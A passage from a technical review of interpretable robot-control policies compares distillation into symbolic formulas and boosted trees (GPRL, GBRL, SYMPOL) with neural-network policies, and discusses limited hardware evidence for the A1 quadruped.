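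The industrial task resembles the A1 most closely, with three continuous actions and 180 inputs (six measurements at each of 30 time steps). The regression also fitted each action separately, as Acero and Li did for each joint. The regression's population was ten times as large as GPRL's on this task, so a small population is unlikely to explain the regression's failure.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to distillation. The regression used only states from the network's own trajectories, so the formulas had no examples of recovering from their own mistakes. Hein and colleagues also did not refit the constants to maximize return. DAgger and refitting might have narrowed the gap.

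Hein and colleagues found that short formulas could beat the network on the real system, and they think the network had overfitted to errors in the learned model. This seems to conflict with the finding that formulas cope worse than networks with a changed simulator, but Hein and colleagues measured average performance and did not search for the worst starting states. Their network had also learned from an imperfect model, so the formulas had more room to improve on it.

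GPRL would take a lot of computation for a walking robot, because every candidate has to control the robot before it can be scored. The search would also have to find twelve formulas, one for each joint, that work together. Fast parallel simulation makes this more feasible than it was in 2017.

### Training boosted trees on reward

One reason to start with a network is that policy-gradient methods adjust parameters gradually, and a tree's thresholds don't allow this. Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2025), in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by computing how the policy's outputs should change instead of its parameters. Their method, GBRL, fits a new tree $h_k$ to those desired changes and adds it to the policy:

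$$F_k(s) = F_{k-1}(s) + \epsilon\,h_k(s) .$$

Suppose the policy's average command in some state is 0.20 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In one trial the robot uses 0.25 instead, and this earns 2 points more than expected. The gradient for the average is

$$2 \times \frac{0.25 - 0.20}{0.1^2} = 10 .$$

If the new tree outputs 10 in this state and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the average command rises to 0.21. Ordinary PPO can supply the gradients for training boosted trees directly, so they do not have to be distilled from a neural network.

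With PPO, GBRL performed about as well as neural networks on simple control tasks and mostly better on grid worlds and simulated football. It did worse on most Atari games when the input was the console's raw memory, which is poorly suited to single-input splits. None of these tasks requires coordinating twelve joints.

Training on reward might also reduce the problem of copied actions, because a policy that relies too heavily on its previous command loses reward if it walks badly.

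The drawback of GBRL is that every update adds trees, and Fuhrer and colleagues list this unlimited growth as a main limitation. If each of the 1,500 PPO updates used for the A1 added 20 trees, the final policy would have 30,000 trees, compared with 1,200 in a distilled GBM with default settings. Each GBRL tree can serve all the joints at once, which would help a reader see how they are coordinated, but 30,000 trees are too many to read. An engineer might have to distill the boosted policy into a smaller one.

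Other methods keep the model small from the start. SYMPOL, by Sascha Marton and colleagues, trains a single decision tree with PPO, using approximate gradients for its splits. Carlo Bosio and Mark Mueller had a language model write short control programs and kept the ones that worked best in simulation. Mania and colleagues trained linear policies for simulated legged robots, and Vincze and colleagues directly trained sets of simple controllers for them.

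Distillation is therefore convenient for control but not required. It is still attractive when a good network already exists, because ten minutes of labelled walking takes far less simulation than training from scratch. It is also the natural choice for explaining that network.

### Physical robots

There is very little hardware evidence that a readable model can run in place of the network. Acero and Li, Cyranka et al., Bastani et al., and Hein et al. report only simulation results, and Fuhrer et al.'s comparisons use simulated tasks and games. The distilled spiking network did balance a physical humanoid, but it was not readable.

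Fuhrer and colleagues' noise test comes closest to reproducing the noise of real sensors. They trained policies without noise on three simple control tasks, then added random errors proportional to each input. The boosted policies lost less reward than the networks. This is encouraging, but a distilled surrogate may react differently, and the test did not cover delays, worn gearboxes or slippery floors.

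In a first trial on the A1, the engineer could use a safety harness and have the network take over when the body tilts too far. The engineer would have to record every takeover, because the surrogate's explanation does not apply while the network is in control.
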